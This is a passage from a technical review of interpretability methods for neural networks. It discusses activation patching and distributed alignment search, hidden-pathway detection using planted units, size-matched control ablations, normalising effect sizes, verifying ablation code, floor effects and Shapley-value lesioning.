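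| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patched B: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Patched B: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

One of the two patched states gives the answer "A" entirely through $r_3$, which is inactive on every natural input. The experiment still looks like a success because both states give "A".

Grant and colleagues then moved the patched states to the nearest point between the two natural A states. The answer "A" disappeared, which they take as confirmation that the divergence had caused it. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the network would not answer "A" at that point whatever had caused the original effect. The point, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), is halfway between the two A states and is the only point between them where the sum is zero. A correction that relies on averages can itself produce an unnatural state, as mean ablation can.

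In an extension of the example, the network has a third answer, C, which depends partly on a context value. Patching the B state through $r_3$ gives "A" when the context value is below 0.75 and "C" when it is above. On natural inputs, the network never answers "C" when the context value is below 1. An experiment that used only context values below 0.75 would miss this difference. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting any divergence that can affect later layers and repeating the intervention in varied contexts, though they concede that nobody can test every context.

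### Training interventions to stay close

As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues trained DAS to keep altered states close to natural ones. For each intervention, they averaged natural states that already had the properties the altered state was supposed to have, then penalised DAS when the altered state differed from this average in position or direction.

In a language model with 7 billion weights, a small penalty brought the altered states closer to the natural ones without reducing the success rate. In a simulated task with ten classes, training on the penalty alone reduced the earth mover's distance between altered and natural states from 0.032 to 0.007, and both versions succeeded more than 99 per cent of the time. The penalty also helped when the learned directions were tested on classes left out of DAS training. Across 30 training runs, the distance accounted for 73 per cent of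 the variation in success on those classes. However, the runs used three training objectives, so some of this relationship may reflect other differences between the objectives.

The penalty reduces all divergence, harmless or not, and a small divergence can still activate a hidden pathway. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled way to tell which divergences are harmful to a given claim.

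### The dispute over hidden pathways in trained networks

A network built by hand shows that hidden pathways are possible, but not that they are common. Researchers had already disagreed about how common they are. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that distributed alignment search (DAS) can find a direction that seems to carry a concept but affects the output by activating a dormant pathway.

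Suppose a state consists of two numbers and later layers read only the second. The state is $h_A = (1, 0)$ on prompt A and $h_B = (-1, 0)$ on prompt B. The first number distinguishes the prompts but is disconnected from the output. The second could change the output but is dormant, because it is 0 on both prompts. Copying the whole state from A into B therefore has no effect. Now copy only the part that lies along the diagonal $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$:

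$$h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v = (-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

The second number is now 1, a value it has on neither prompt, and the output changes. A researcher who tested only the diagonal might conclude that the network stores the difference between the prompts there.

Makelov and colleagues report a real case in the name-completion task that Li and Janson also used. DAS found a direction inside a feed-forward block that seemed to encode the positions of the names, although earlier work had found that this block contributed almost nothing to the task. They expect such directions to be widespread. When one component sends information to a later one, they argue, every feed-forward block in between probably contains one, because many directions in a block's hidden activations don't affect its output. They don't reject the method altogether, since in the same task DAS also found a direction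 in the tokens' vectors that passed further tests of its role.

Wu and colleagues, several of whom had developed DAS, disputed both this interpretation and how often the problem arises in practice. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, cite the reply by Wu and colleagues to support a more ordinary explanation, that the genuine signal can span more directions than researchers expect, so a direction that looks like a shortcut may be part of the normal mechanism.

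The two cases are easy to confuse. Suppose the states in the example were instead (1, 1) on prompt A and (−1, −1) on prompt B. The diagonal still includes the disconnected first number, but copying A's value along it now turns B's state exactly into A's. A disconnected part in a learned direction therefore doesn't show that the direction is an illusion. The test is whether the part that later layers read varies on natural inputs.

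Even the original example can be described without a dormant route. Copying along the other diagonal, $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, sets the second number to −1 instead of 1, so one could say that the network has two active signals that normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues accept that this description is mathematically equivalent, but think it implausible that so many blocks would contain perfectly cancelling pairs. Grant and colleagues also consider exact cancellation unlikely in practice, except where a layer's inputs vary in only a few directions.

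*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) derives a general rule from the same arithmetic. For small changes, if researchers divide a state into perpendicular parts, the effects of copying each part add up to the effect of copying the whole. In the example, the diagonals' effects of +1 and −1 add up to the whole's effect of 0. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts move the output in the opposite direction.

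DAS usually trains on an objective that keeps rewarding larger effects, so it tends to select such parts. On one benchmark, its median score was two to three times that of copying the whole state. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match the effect of changing the entire input instead, most of the excess disappeared. This result does not show whether the opposing parts are dormant or active in normal operation, but an effect larger than that of the whole state is a warning sign that the search partly produced it.

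### Hidden pathways with a known answer

The dispute was hard to resolve because nobody knew which interventions on a trained network had succeeded for the right reason. Liu and Chen added hidden pathways to four language models, with 124 million to 7 billion weights, to create cases in which they did know. The models had to choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", or between "he" and "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that".

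Each planted unit calculates

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(u \cdot x - b)$$

where $x$ is the input to a later layer and $u$ is a chosen direction. Liu and Chen set $b$ slightly above the highest value that $u \cdot x$ reached on any of their prompts. If that maximum was 3, for example, $b$ might be 3.4. The unit is then silent on all the prompts and fires only when an intervention pushes the layer further along $u$ than any prompt does. After each successful intervention, they switched the planted units off and ran it again. If the answer reverted, the intervention had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

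Liu and Chen first tested whether distance from the natural range could identify wrong-mechanism successes. They scored each measure by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success above a randomly chosen genuine one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the pronoun task, distance to the nearest natural state scored between 0.21 and 0.46, which means the wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to natural states than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a small push can be enough to trigger a planted pathway, while changing the answer through the normal mechanism often takes a larger one. A large distance also doesn't show that the mechanism is wrong, because a state can move a long way in directions that later layers ignore.

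Their own test, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), looks at what happens after the intervention. For every later feed-forward neuron, they record the range of its activations on natural prompts that lead to the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1 per cent at each end. They then repeat the intervention while holding each neuron within its range, and calculate

$$\mathrm{HPC} = \frac{\max(0,\; L - L_{\text{clamped}})}{L_{\text{natural}}}$$

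where $L$ is the chosen answer's lead over the other answer in logits, $L_{\text{clamped}}$ is its lead with the neurons held in range, and $L_{\text{natural}}$ is the median lead on natural prompts. If an intervention gives "she" a lead of 5, clamping reduces the lead to 1, and a typical natural lead is 4, the HPC is 1. Unusual activity has then supplied as much of the lead as a natural prompt normally provides. Divergence that later layers ignore gives an HPC of zero.

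The test depends on how the hidden pathway acts. In some versions, Liu and Chen spread its output over 64 existing neurons, which could leave their natural ranges. In the hardest version, they spread it over 128 neurons and kept each one within its range, so that only the combination was unnatural. For these cases they also tried moving each layer's activations towards nearby natural patterns before clamping. Here are some of the scores:

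| Model and task | Planted pathway | Distance to nearest natural state | Clamping | Natural patterns, then clamping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, pronouns | Out of range | 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| GPT-2, pronouns | In range | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Pythia-6.9B, pronouns | Out of range | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Pythia-6.9B, pronouns | In range | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pronouns | Out of range | 0.31 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
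| Qwen2.5-7B, pronouns | In range | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, "is" or "are" | Out of range | 0.23 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, "is" or "are" | In range | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

Clamping works well when individual neurons leave their ranges, with average scores from 0.82 to 1.00 across all the models. This is partly by design, since the test looks for neurons outside their ranges. The scores are also averages over separate experiments, and when Liu and Chen pooled the interventions, clamping scored only 0.68 to 0.77 for GPT-2 on the pronoun task. The in-range pathways are the more informative test, and no version of the detector handles them reliably.

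DAS, an automatic search method, also readily used the planted pathways as shortcuts. When it was trained on the pronoun task in a model with out-of-range pathways, 81 to 100 per cent of its successes depended mainly on those pathways. In GPT-2, penalising unnatural activity in later layers cut this share to below 5 per cent. But when Liu and Chen barred DAS from the directions that carry the genuine signal, at least 92 per cent of its remaining successes on this task still came from planted pathways, even with the penalty. A high success rate for DAS is therefore weak evidence that it has found the normal mechanism.

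### What the detector finds in unmodified models

Liu and Chen also ran the clamping test on the original models, which had no planted pathways. For the standard methods, at most 0.8 per cent of successes had an HPC above 1. They then excluded the direction that DAS normally finds and the direction in which the states varied most. In Pythia-6.9B, DAS still succeeded 2,232 times, and none of these successes had an HPC above 1. This fits the explanation that the genuine signal extends over many directions, and counts against the view that success outside the main directions usually comes from a hidden pathway.

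In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, 49 of 154 successes on the "is" or "are" task and 10 of 71 on the pronoun task had an HPC above 1 with the same directions excluded. All 59 involved neurons that are active in normal operation but had left their usual ranges. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates, because later layers may respond to the clamping itself and make the dependence look larger than it is.

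Despite the reassuring results, the original models could contain many undetected pathways that depend on unnatural combinations of activations, with each neuron still in its usual range. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught at most 2.6 per cent of wrong-mechanism successes of this kind, compared with 80 to 94 per cent when neurons left their ranges. The test also covers only feed-forward neurons at the last token, so it would miss a route through the attention heads. The experiments did not include zero ablation, so they don't show how often zeroing opens a hidden pathway in these models.

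### Auditing a real experiment

Most researchers who check for unnatural states still measure them at the point of intervention. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of what such a check can establish. The researchers showed the language model Gemma 3 27B a question with the model's own earlier answer, and asked it to rate its confidence by choosing one of ten options from "No chance" to "Almost certain". They wanted to know whether the model works out its confidence only when it has to give the rating, or has already stored that information soon after the answer.

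The interventions targeted the line break immediately after the answer, before the request for a rating. Adding a "high confidence" direction there raised the rating, and subtracting it lowered the rating. When the answer had been corrupted, restoring the line break's normal state partly restored the rating. Mean ablation at the line break partly disrupted the rating. The same interventions on the next token had little or no effect.

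To test whether unnatural states could explain this, Kumaran and colleagues compared the state before the intervention, $h$, with the state after it, $h'$:

$$\text{cosine similarity} = \frac{h \cdot h'}{\|h\|\,\|h'\|} \qquad\qquad \text{norm ratio} = \frac{\|h'\|}{\|h\|}$$

A cosine similarity of 1 means that the two states point in the same direction, and a norm ratio of 1 means that they have the same length. For comparison, they calculated both measures for pairs of natural states from 3,000 trials. The results at layer 25, where the effects were near their strongest, were:

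| Comparison | Cosine, line break | Cosine, next token | Norm ratio, line break | Norm ratio, next token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural pairs (5th to 95th percentile) | 0.998–1.000 | 0.997–1.000 | 0.90–1.10 | 0.90–1.11 |
| Added direction, strength 2 | 0.999 | 0.998–0.999 | 0.96–1.04 | 0.96–1.04 |
| Added direction, strength 5 | 0.992–0.994 | 0.993–0.995 | 0.91–1.10 | 0.91–1.10 |
| Restored state | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
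| Mean ablation | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.999 |

The audit is fairly good evidence against the idea that any disturbance of this size would change the rating. The next token serves as a size-matched control. Its state moved by about as much as the line break's, but it did not show the same effect.

The cosines give less support to the claim that the altered states stayed within natural variation, because at strength 5 every one is below the 5th percentile for natural pairs. A drop in cosine from 0.998 to 0.992 roughly doubles the angle, from about 3.6 degrees to 7.3. At this strength, the added vector is 15 per cent as long as the state. The weaker version, at strength 2, stayed within the natural range on both measures and still changed the ratings, so the main finding does not depend on the stronger one.

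An altered state can also have a high cosine similarity to the original and still contain a new pattern. The natural states are nearly parallel even on different questions, which suggests that they share a large common part. Suppose the first number in a state is always 100, the second varies from −5 to 5, and the third is always 0. Changing (100, 0, 0) to (100, 0, 5) gives a cosine of 0.999 and a norm ratio of 1.001, although no natural input ever changes the third number. If later layers respond to that number, the intervention could open a hidden pathway and still pass the audit easily. Comparing the change with the natural variation in the same direction would reveal this.

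The equal drift at the two tokens does not rule out a hidden pathway either. Later layers may read the line break and ignore the next token, so an unnatural state could matter at the line break but not at the next token.

Another experiment by Kumaran and colleagues is more informative here. They replaced the state at the line break with the state from a different question, matched for length. The rating fell when the other question had a low-confidence answer and rose when it had a high-confidence one. These shifts exceeded the disruption caused by swapping states between answers of similar confidence. Each substitute was a natural state for that position, and a hidden pathway could produce this pattern only if it responded to the other answer's confidence. The swap still combines one question's line break with another question's text, which never happens in ordinary use. Clamping later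 neurons during the swap would test whether that mismatch matters, at least where it pushes individual neurons outside their normal range.

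## Controls that give an effect size a scale

An effect size needs a comparison to be meaningful, even when the ablation keeps activations within their natural range. In one image classifier, ablating a certain block lowers accuracy by 1.13 percentage points, more than ablating any of the other 11. But a random disturbance of the same size at the same place lowers accuracy by 1.29 points, so the 1.13-point drop alone does not show that the block is especially important. Different comparisons rule out different explanations for a drop in performance.

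### Random units

The simplest control is to ablate the same number of randomly chosen units. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, used this control to test whether certain neurons in OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model that writes code, help the model use elements of Python such as the "for" loop. For each element, Wilam compared neuron activations on code that uses the element with activations where the same word plays another role, such as in a comment. Wilam selected the 5 per cent of neurons with the largest differences, relative to each neuron's ordinary variation, then zeroed these 7,373 neurons and measured how much the model's probability fell on tokens that the element's grammar requires.

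Sixteen elements have such tokens. In the fully trained model, zeroing the selected neurons raised the loss by a median of 0.40 nats more than zeroing an average random set of the same size, and it raised the loss more for 14 of the 16 elements. The largest difference was 5.95 nats, for "try".

Doing more damage than the average random set is a fairly weak test. A few random sets do great damage because they happen to include neurons that the whole model relies on. For 8 of the 16 elements, ablating the selected neurons did more damage than ablating any of 320 random sets. Early in training, this was true for only two elements.

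The number of random sets limits what such a comparison can establish. If $k$ out of $B$ random sets do at least as much damage as the selected set, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}$$

With 320 random sets, an element's p-value can't be lower than 1/321, or 0.00312. Because Wilam tested 16 elements, the Holm correction for multiple tests requires the smallest p-value to be no higher than 0.05/16, or 0.00313. The eight elements only just pass. With 300 random sets, no element could have passed, however large its effect.

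Wilam did not express the effects in standard deviations of the random sets because a few extreme sets made the standard deviation grow with the number of draws. The random sets match the selected sets in number of neurons but not in the size of the disturbance, so some of the excess damage may come from larger activations. Selecting neurons without regard to the kind of token or its place in the prompt raised the median excess from 0.40 to 0.73 nats. Wilam attributes this increase to neurons whose activations are large only because of where they are read.

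Random units can match the selected ones in other ways too. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026), the language model GPT-2 small reads four random words, then the first three again, and has to predict the fourth. Huang used 100 prompts to find the five of the model's 144 attention heads whose ablation did the most damage, then measured their effects on 100 new prompts. The new prompts matter because the top five heads on any set of prompts rank there partly by luck.

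Zeroing one of these five heads lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.412 nats on average. The average was 0.029 nats for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers, and none of the 1,000 draws of either kind reached 0.412. This is good evidence that the five heads matter more for copying than most other heads, including those in the same layers.

A control task is needed to show that the heads' role is specific to copying. Ablating the same heads also lowered the log-probability of correct answers to addition problems by about 0.27 nats. The difference between the effects on the two tasks, 0.139 nats, did not reliably exceed the difference for random heads (p = 0.078). When Huang repeated the experiment with 500 prompts per task, the difference between tasks shrank to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274). In DistilGPT2, a smaller model, the heads selected by the same procedure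 did have a reliably larger effect on copying.

### Random disturbances of the same size

A stricter control keeps the place and the size of the disturbance and randomises only its direction. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, tested it on the classifier from the start of this section. The smallest version, MambaVision-T, has six attention blocks and six Mamba blocks, which process the image as a sequence. Kousar and Zia replaced each block's output $x$ with its mean $\bar{x}$, which amounts to adding

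$$\Delta = \bar{x} - x$$

For the control, they left $x$ in place and added the same numbers in a shuffled order. They tested every block on 50,000 photographs with ten different shuffles. The difference between the two kinds of damage, which they call the content effect, is positive if the real ablation does more harm. Here are five of the 12 blocks, with losses of accuracy in percentage points:

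| Block | Mean ablation | Shuffled disturbance | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2B4 (attention) | 1.13 | 1.29 | −0.16 |
| L2B5 (attention) | 0.58 | 0.62 | −0.04 |
| L2B0 (Mamba) | 0.28 | 0.20 | +0.08 |
| L2B1 (Mamba) | 0.08 | 0.11 | −0.02 |
| L3B3 (attention) | 0.23 | 0.04 | +0.19 |

After correction for 12 tests, only L3B3 had a reliable content effect, meaning that ablating it did clearly more damage than a random disturbance. Ranking the blocks by raw damage would have put L2B4 first and L3B3 eighth.

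Kousar and Zia ran the same test on two classifiers without Mamba blocks to check that the control does not always match the real ablation. The real ablation did up to 4.2 points more damage than the shuffled disturbance in DeiT-Small and up to 1.0 point more in Swin-T, so the test can detect a content effect when there is one.

A single shuffle is not enough to estimate the content effect. For the first block of Swin-T, one shuffle gave +1.65 points, but the average over ten was +0.32. Shuffling can also do more damage than a fair control should, because it may move a large change into a channel that normally varies little. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, the shuffled disturbance caused a drop of 10.1 points, compared with only 1.4 for the real ablation. Kousar and Zia therefore tried a second control, which keeps each number in its own channel but gives it a random sign. In MambaVision-T,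 the average content effect was close to zero with both controls.

The two disturbances can do equal damage for different reasons. Suppose a block with two channels outputs (3, 0), and its mean output is (0, 0). Mean ablation adds (−3, 0), which deletes the signal and leaves (0, 0). The shuffled control adds (0, −3), which keeps the signal but puts a false one in the second channel, giving (3, −3). If both lower accuracy by one point, the lost signal may still have caused all the harm in the first case. The control shows that the size of L2B4's effect is no evidence of what the block computes, but the block may still compute something useful.

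Kousar and Zia argue that the damage mostly reflects how sensitive the network is at each position. Among the attention blocks, shuffled disturbances did damage almost in proportion to their relative size. Kousar and Zia can't tell whether attention itself or its position causes the sensitivity, because attention blocks always follow Mamba blocks within a stage of this network.

### Dividing by the size of the disturbance

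Another option is to divide each effect by the size of the intervention that caused it. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, found that this can reverse a conclusion. Noël used sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a model's state from a small number of features. To ablate a feature, Noël subtracted $a\,d$ from the model's state, where $d$ is the feature's direction and $a$ is its activation, so the ablation was larger when the feature was more active. The median ablation size was 3.60 for the rarest tenth of features and 14.76 for the most common tenth.

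Noël asked whether the rarest features of a trained autoencoder affect the language model Gemma-2-2B more than equally rare features of an untrained, random one. The outcome was the KL divergence caused by each ablation. The table gives the typical ratio of the trained features' effects to the random features' effects:

| Measure | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.683 | 0.459 to 0.961 |
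| KL divergence per unit of disturbance | 1.687 | 1.171 to 2.498 |

The trained features appear about a third less influential than random ones on the raw measure, and about two thirds more influential after the division. Both rows use the same features and model.

Noël recommends reporting the normalised figure, but the right choice depends on the question. An engineer who plans to delete features needs the raw effect, because deletion removes each feature at its actual strength. A researcher who wants to know whether training found directions the model is especially sensitive to needs the normalised effect, which accounts for that strength.

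Dividing an effect by the size of the disturbance only partly corrects for size. For small disturbances, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the size. If disturbances of 1 and 2 along equally sensitive directions cause divergences of 0.01 and 0.04, dividing by size gives 0.01 and 0.02, so the larger disturbance still looks twice as effective. The effect of very large disturbances may level off, and then division makes them look too weak. Comparing disturbances of equal size, as Kousar and Zia do, avoids both problems.

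Effects also need to be measured at the same tokens. Researchers usually ablate a feature at the token where it is most active, but that token depends on the autoencoder. Noël trained six autoencoders from the same starting weights, so that each feature kept its identity across them. Between any two autoencoders, on average only 13.9 per cent of features were most active at the same token. When Noël measured each autoencoder at the tokens where its own features were most active, apparent differences between autoencoders in the effects of particular features made up 7.6 per cent of the variation in effects. Measuring all six at common tokens reduced this share to about zero. In a second model, Gemma-3-1B, it fell from 11.9 per cent to 2.4 or 6.3 per cent, depending on how Noël chose the common tokens.

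### Checking that the code ablates the right unit

None of these comparisons helps if the program ablates something other than the intended component. Huang found such an error while auditing existing code. An attention block calculates a separate result for each head, then combines them through a matrix called the output projection. The code overwrote part of the block's output after this mixing, when no part of the output belonged to a single head.

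Suppose two heads produce 2 and 1, and the block outputs their sum and difference, (3, 1). Ablating the first head before the block mixes the two values leaves 0 and 1, so the output becomes (1, −1). Zeroing the block's first output instead gives (0, 1), which removes part of each head's contribution and leaves the rest in place.

On the copying task, the effects of the 144 faulty ablations correlated at only 0.057 with those of the correct ones. The five most important heads according to the faulty ablations included none of the five according to the correct ones. In DistilGPT2, the correlation was 0.001, and the top five again had no overlap.

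Comparing the chosen heads with random ones would not necessarily expose this error, because the same code would ablate the random heads wrongly too. Testing the code directly is better. Huang's tests confirm that the program zeroes only the requested head's result, that it does so before the mixing, and that switching off the intervention restores the original output exactly. Kousar and Zia also ran their whole procedure with an intervention that changes nothing and confirmed that the predictions stayed the same.

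Averaging the results can also introduce errors. Noël calculated how much of the variation in a model's activations a published autoencoder reproduces, where 1 is perfect and a negative score is worse than always guessing the average. Including the special token at the start of each text changed the score from 0.863 to −3.5. The model's state at that token is so large, and the autoencoder rebuilds it so badly, that this one token outweighs all the others.

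### Floors, ceilings and confidence

An effect can also look small because the outcome measure is already at its limit. GPT-2 small got none of Huang's additions right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. The log-probability of the correct answers could still fall from its average of −7.44.

Accuracy on the copying task was 99.5 per cent, which left plenty of room for it to fall, but it might not fall even if the model became much less confident in the correct word. The average log-probability of −0.83 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.44 for the correct word. Losing another 0.412 nats, the average effect of the five selected heads, would reduce that to 0.29, and the correct word could still be more probable than any other.

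Comparing raw falls in accuracy between tasks also misleads when accuracy starts further above chance on one task than on the other. Suppose guessing gives 50 per cent on two tasks, and an ablation lowers accuracy from 95 to 75 per cent on the easy task and from 55 to 51 per cent on the hard one. Accuracy falls by 20 points on the easy task and 4 on the hard one, but the network loses 44 per cent of its accuracy above chance on the easy task (20 of 45 points) and 80 per cent on the hard one (4 of 5 points). Researchers should report the starting accuracy and the chance level so that readers can make this calculation.

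Log-probability has a different weakness, because it also changes when a network becomes more or less confident without becoming more or less accurate. In MambaVision-T, ablating L3B3 lowered accuracy more than the shuffled disturbance did, but it left the average log-probability of the correct category higher than the disturbance did, and slightly higher than in the intact network. The intact network is underconfident, with an average confidence of 61 per cent and an accuracy of 82.2 per cent, so greater confidence can raise the average log-probability even while the network makes more mistakes.

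Kousar and Zia also recorded the rank of the correct category among all 1,000, because scaling every logit by the same positive number changes the confidence but not the rank. The real and shuffled disturbances of L3B3 had almost the same effect on rank, so the difference in log-probability was mostly a difference in confidence.

### Ablating several units together

Ablating one unit at a time can miss a unit that matters, because another may do the same job. Suppose a main unit and a backup each carry a signal of 1, and the output is the larger of the two. Removing either unit leaves the output at 1, so each single ablation has an effect of zero. Removing both lowers the output to 0. Finding out whether a backup was active all along or switched on after the damage requires intermediate doses.

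Single ablations can also make a unit look essential when its only job is to cancel the influence of another. Suppose A triggers a harmful response unless B restrains it. The table compares this pair with the backups, scoring normal performance as 1 and failure as 0:

| Units left working | A and B are backups | B restrains A |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 1 |
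| Neither | 0 | 1 |

In the right-hand column, removing B alone ruins performance, but removing both A and B restores it. The Sprague effect in neuroscience is a similar reversal, seen in experiments where a second brain lesion relieved a deficit caused by the first.

Researchers lesioned every part of a small network that plays the arcade game Space Invaders. An evolutionary algorithm had designed the network, which has 19 neurons and 51 connections. It scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random moves. Removing the output neuron for "do nothing" had almost no effect on the score, but cutting that neuron's connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection.

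The neuron's connection to itself inhibits it. Without that connection, an input excites the neuron until it takes control and the player stops acting. Removing the whole neuron is harmless because it removes the excitation as well as the inhibition. The self-connection mainly stops another connection from interfering, but because cutting it does more damage than any other single cut, a reader could wrongly conclude that it helps the network to play.

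To take such interactions into account, the researchers estimated each part's Shapley value, which is the average change in performance when the part joins every possible combination of the others. For two units, with $v$ as the performance of the units left working, the value of A is

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(A) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(A,B) - v(B)\big]$$

where $\varnothing$ means that neither unit is working. Each of the backups gets ½, although both single ablations had no effect. In the other pair, B gets +½ and A gets −½. The game-playing network gave similar results, with a high positive value for the inhibitory connection and a negative one for the input that it restrains.

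Calculating Shapley values exactly takes a lot of computation. Nineteen neurons have 524,288 possible combinations, and 51 connections have more than two million billion, so the researchers estimated the values from random samples. The objection that the silenced state never occurs also applies more strongly to Shapley values than to single ablations. Shapley values give equal weight to every number of missing units, so much of the average comes from networks that have lost most of their parts. They therefore measure a unit's contribution across many damaged networks as well as in normal operation.

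Researchers can also ablate a few meaningful groups of components together. When Kousar and Zia removed all six attention blocks from MambaVision-T, accuracy fell by 20.58 points, almost seven times the sum of the drops from removing each block alone. Shuffled disturbances at all six blocks lowered accuracy by only 4.22 points.

This comparison is slightly unfair because separate shuffles destroy alignment between the disturbances. Two disturbances of length 3 add to 6 if they point the same way, but to only about 4.2 if they are at right angles. Kousar and Zia therefore also used the same shuffle for all the blocks within a stage, which raised the damage to 7.81 points. The remaining 12.77 points are good evidence that the blocks carry something the network depends on, even though ablating them one at a time revealed this for only one block.

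The group result doesn't measure each block's contribution, but there is more direct evidence for L2B4. The loss from removing it together with its neighbour L2B5 was 2.16 points greater than the sum of the losses from removing each alone. When Kousar and Zia applied the same shuffle to both blocks instead, the corresponding excess was only 1.32 points. For the three other pairs they checked this way, the excesses from removal and shuffling differed by less than 0.1 points, and not reliably.

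### Small effects and null results

Removing a unit can do little harm even when its activity is highly informative. Researchers often train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to recognise an image's category from a network's activations, and treat the most selective units as the most important. *Much Easier Said Than Done* (2022) reports that ablating highly selective units caused only small deficits, and only in some cases. In four image classifiers, a unit's selectivity combined with its average activity was a better predictor of the damage from ablating groups of units.

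A selective unit's activity differs between categories, but later layers may not use that difference or may get the same information from other units. Zeroing a rectifier unit changes its output by an average amount equal to its average activity, so zeroing more active units could do more damage simply because the change is larger. A control disturbance of the same average size would help separate this explanation from a real difference in importance.

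Averaging can also make an important unit look unimportant. If a classifier has 1,000 equally common categories and a unit matters for only one of them, removing the unit can lower overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, even if the network never recognises that category again. Reporting accuracy for each category separately would reveal the loss.

A result that is not statistically significant does not show that there is no effect, because the experiment may have been too small to detect one. An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out every effect larger than a chosen size. Kousar and Zia set this limit at 0.10 points. Across the 12 blocks of MambaVision-T, the 90 per cent interval for the average content effect ran from −0.044 to +0.016, well inside the limit.

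The meaning of this result depends on the limit. A loss of 0.10 points is 50 of the 50,000 photographs, enough to lose one whole category. An average near zero can also hide positive and negative effects that cancel out, as happened in Swin-T. The average ablation lowered accuracy by only 0.34 points in MambaVision-T, compared with 1.66 in Swin-T and 2.10 in DeiT-Small, so content effects in MambaVision-T had less room to be large.

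Kousar and Zia therefore also scaled the content effects by the damage itself. They squared each block's content effect, subtracted an allowance for sampling noise (setting negative results to zero) and summed the results. They then divided the total by the sum of the squared damages and took the square root. The resulting content share is 0 if the shuffled disturbance reproduces the damage in every block, and 1 if the content effects are as large as the damage. It was 0.20 for MambaVision-T, 0.24 for Swin-T and 0.91 for DeiT-Small. Relative to the damage, content therefore mattered about as much in MambaVision-T as in Swin-T. MambaVision-T was more distinctive in how little the loss of any single block harmed it.

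Near-duplicate units are often a plausible reason for a small effect, but researchers still have to test that explanation. Noël points out that when one of two similar features is ablated, the other can still represent the same concept. Masking by duplicates alone would give features with closer duplicates smaller effects, but in a published autoencoder those features had slightly larger effects, with a correlation of 0.22.

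A null result is more convincing if the same method finds an effect where one should exist. Mamba blocks adjust how they combine parts of an image according to its content. When Kousar and Zia replaced these adjustments with fixed average values in one block of an image classifier at a time, accuracy fell by at most 0.23 points. To check that their code disabled the adjustments, they applied it to a Mamba language model that had to repeat random sequences of tokens, a task that depends on them. The intact model predicted the second copy of a sequence 5.81 nats better than the first. Fixing any one of the three adjustable quantities at its average reduced this advantage to 0.5 nats or less, so the small effects in the image classifier were not due to code that failed to disable the adjustments. Fixing all three quantities in all six of the classifier's Mamba blocks together lowered accuracy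 by 1.14 points, about one and a half times the sum of the losses from fixing one block at a time.
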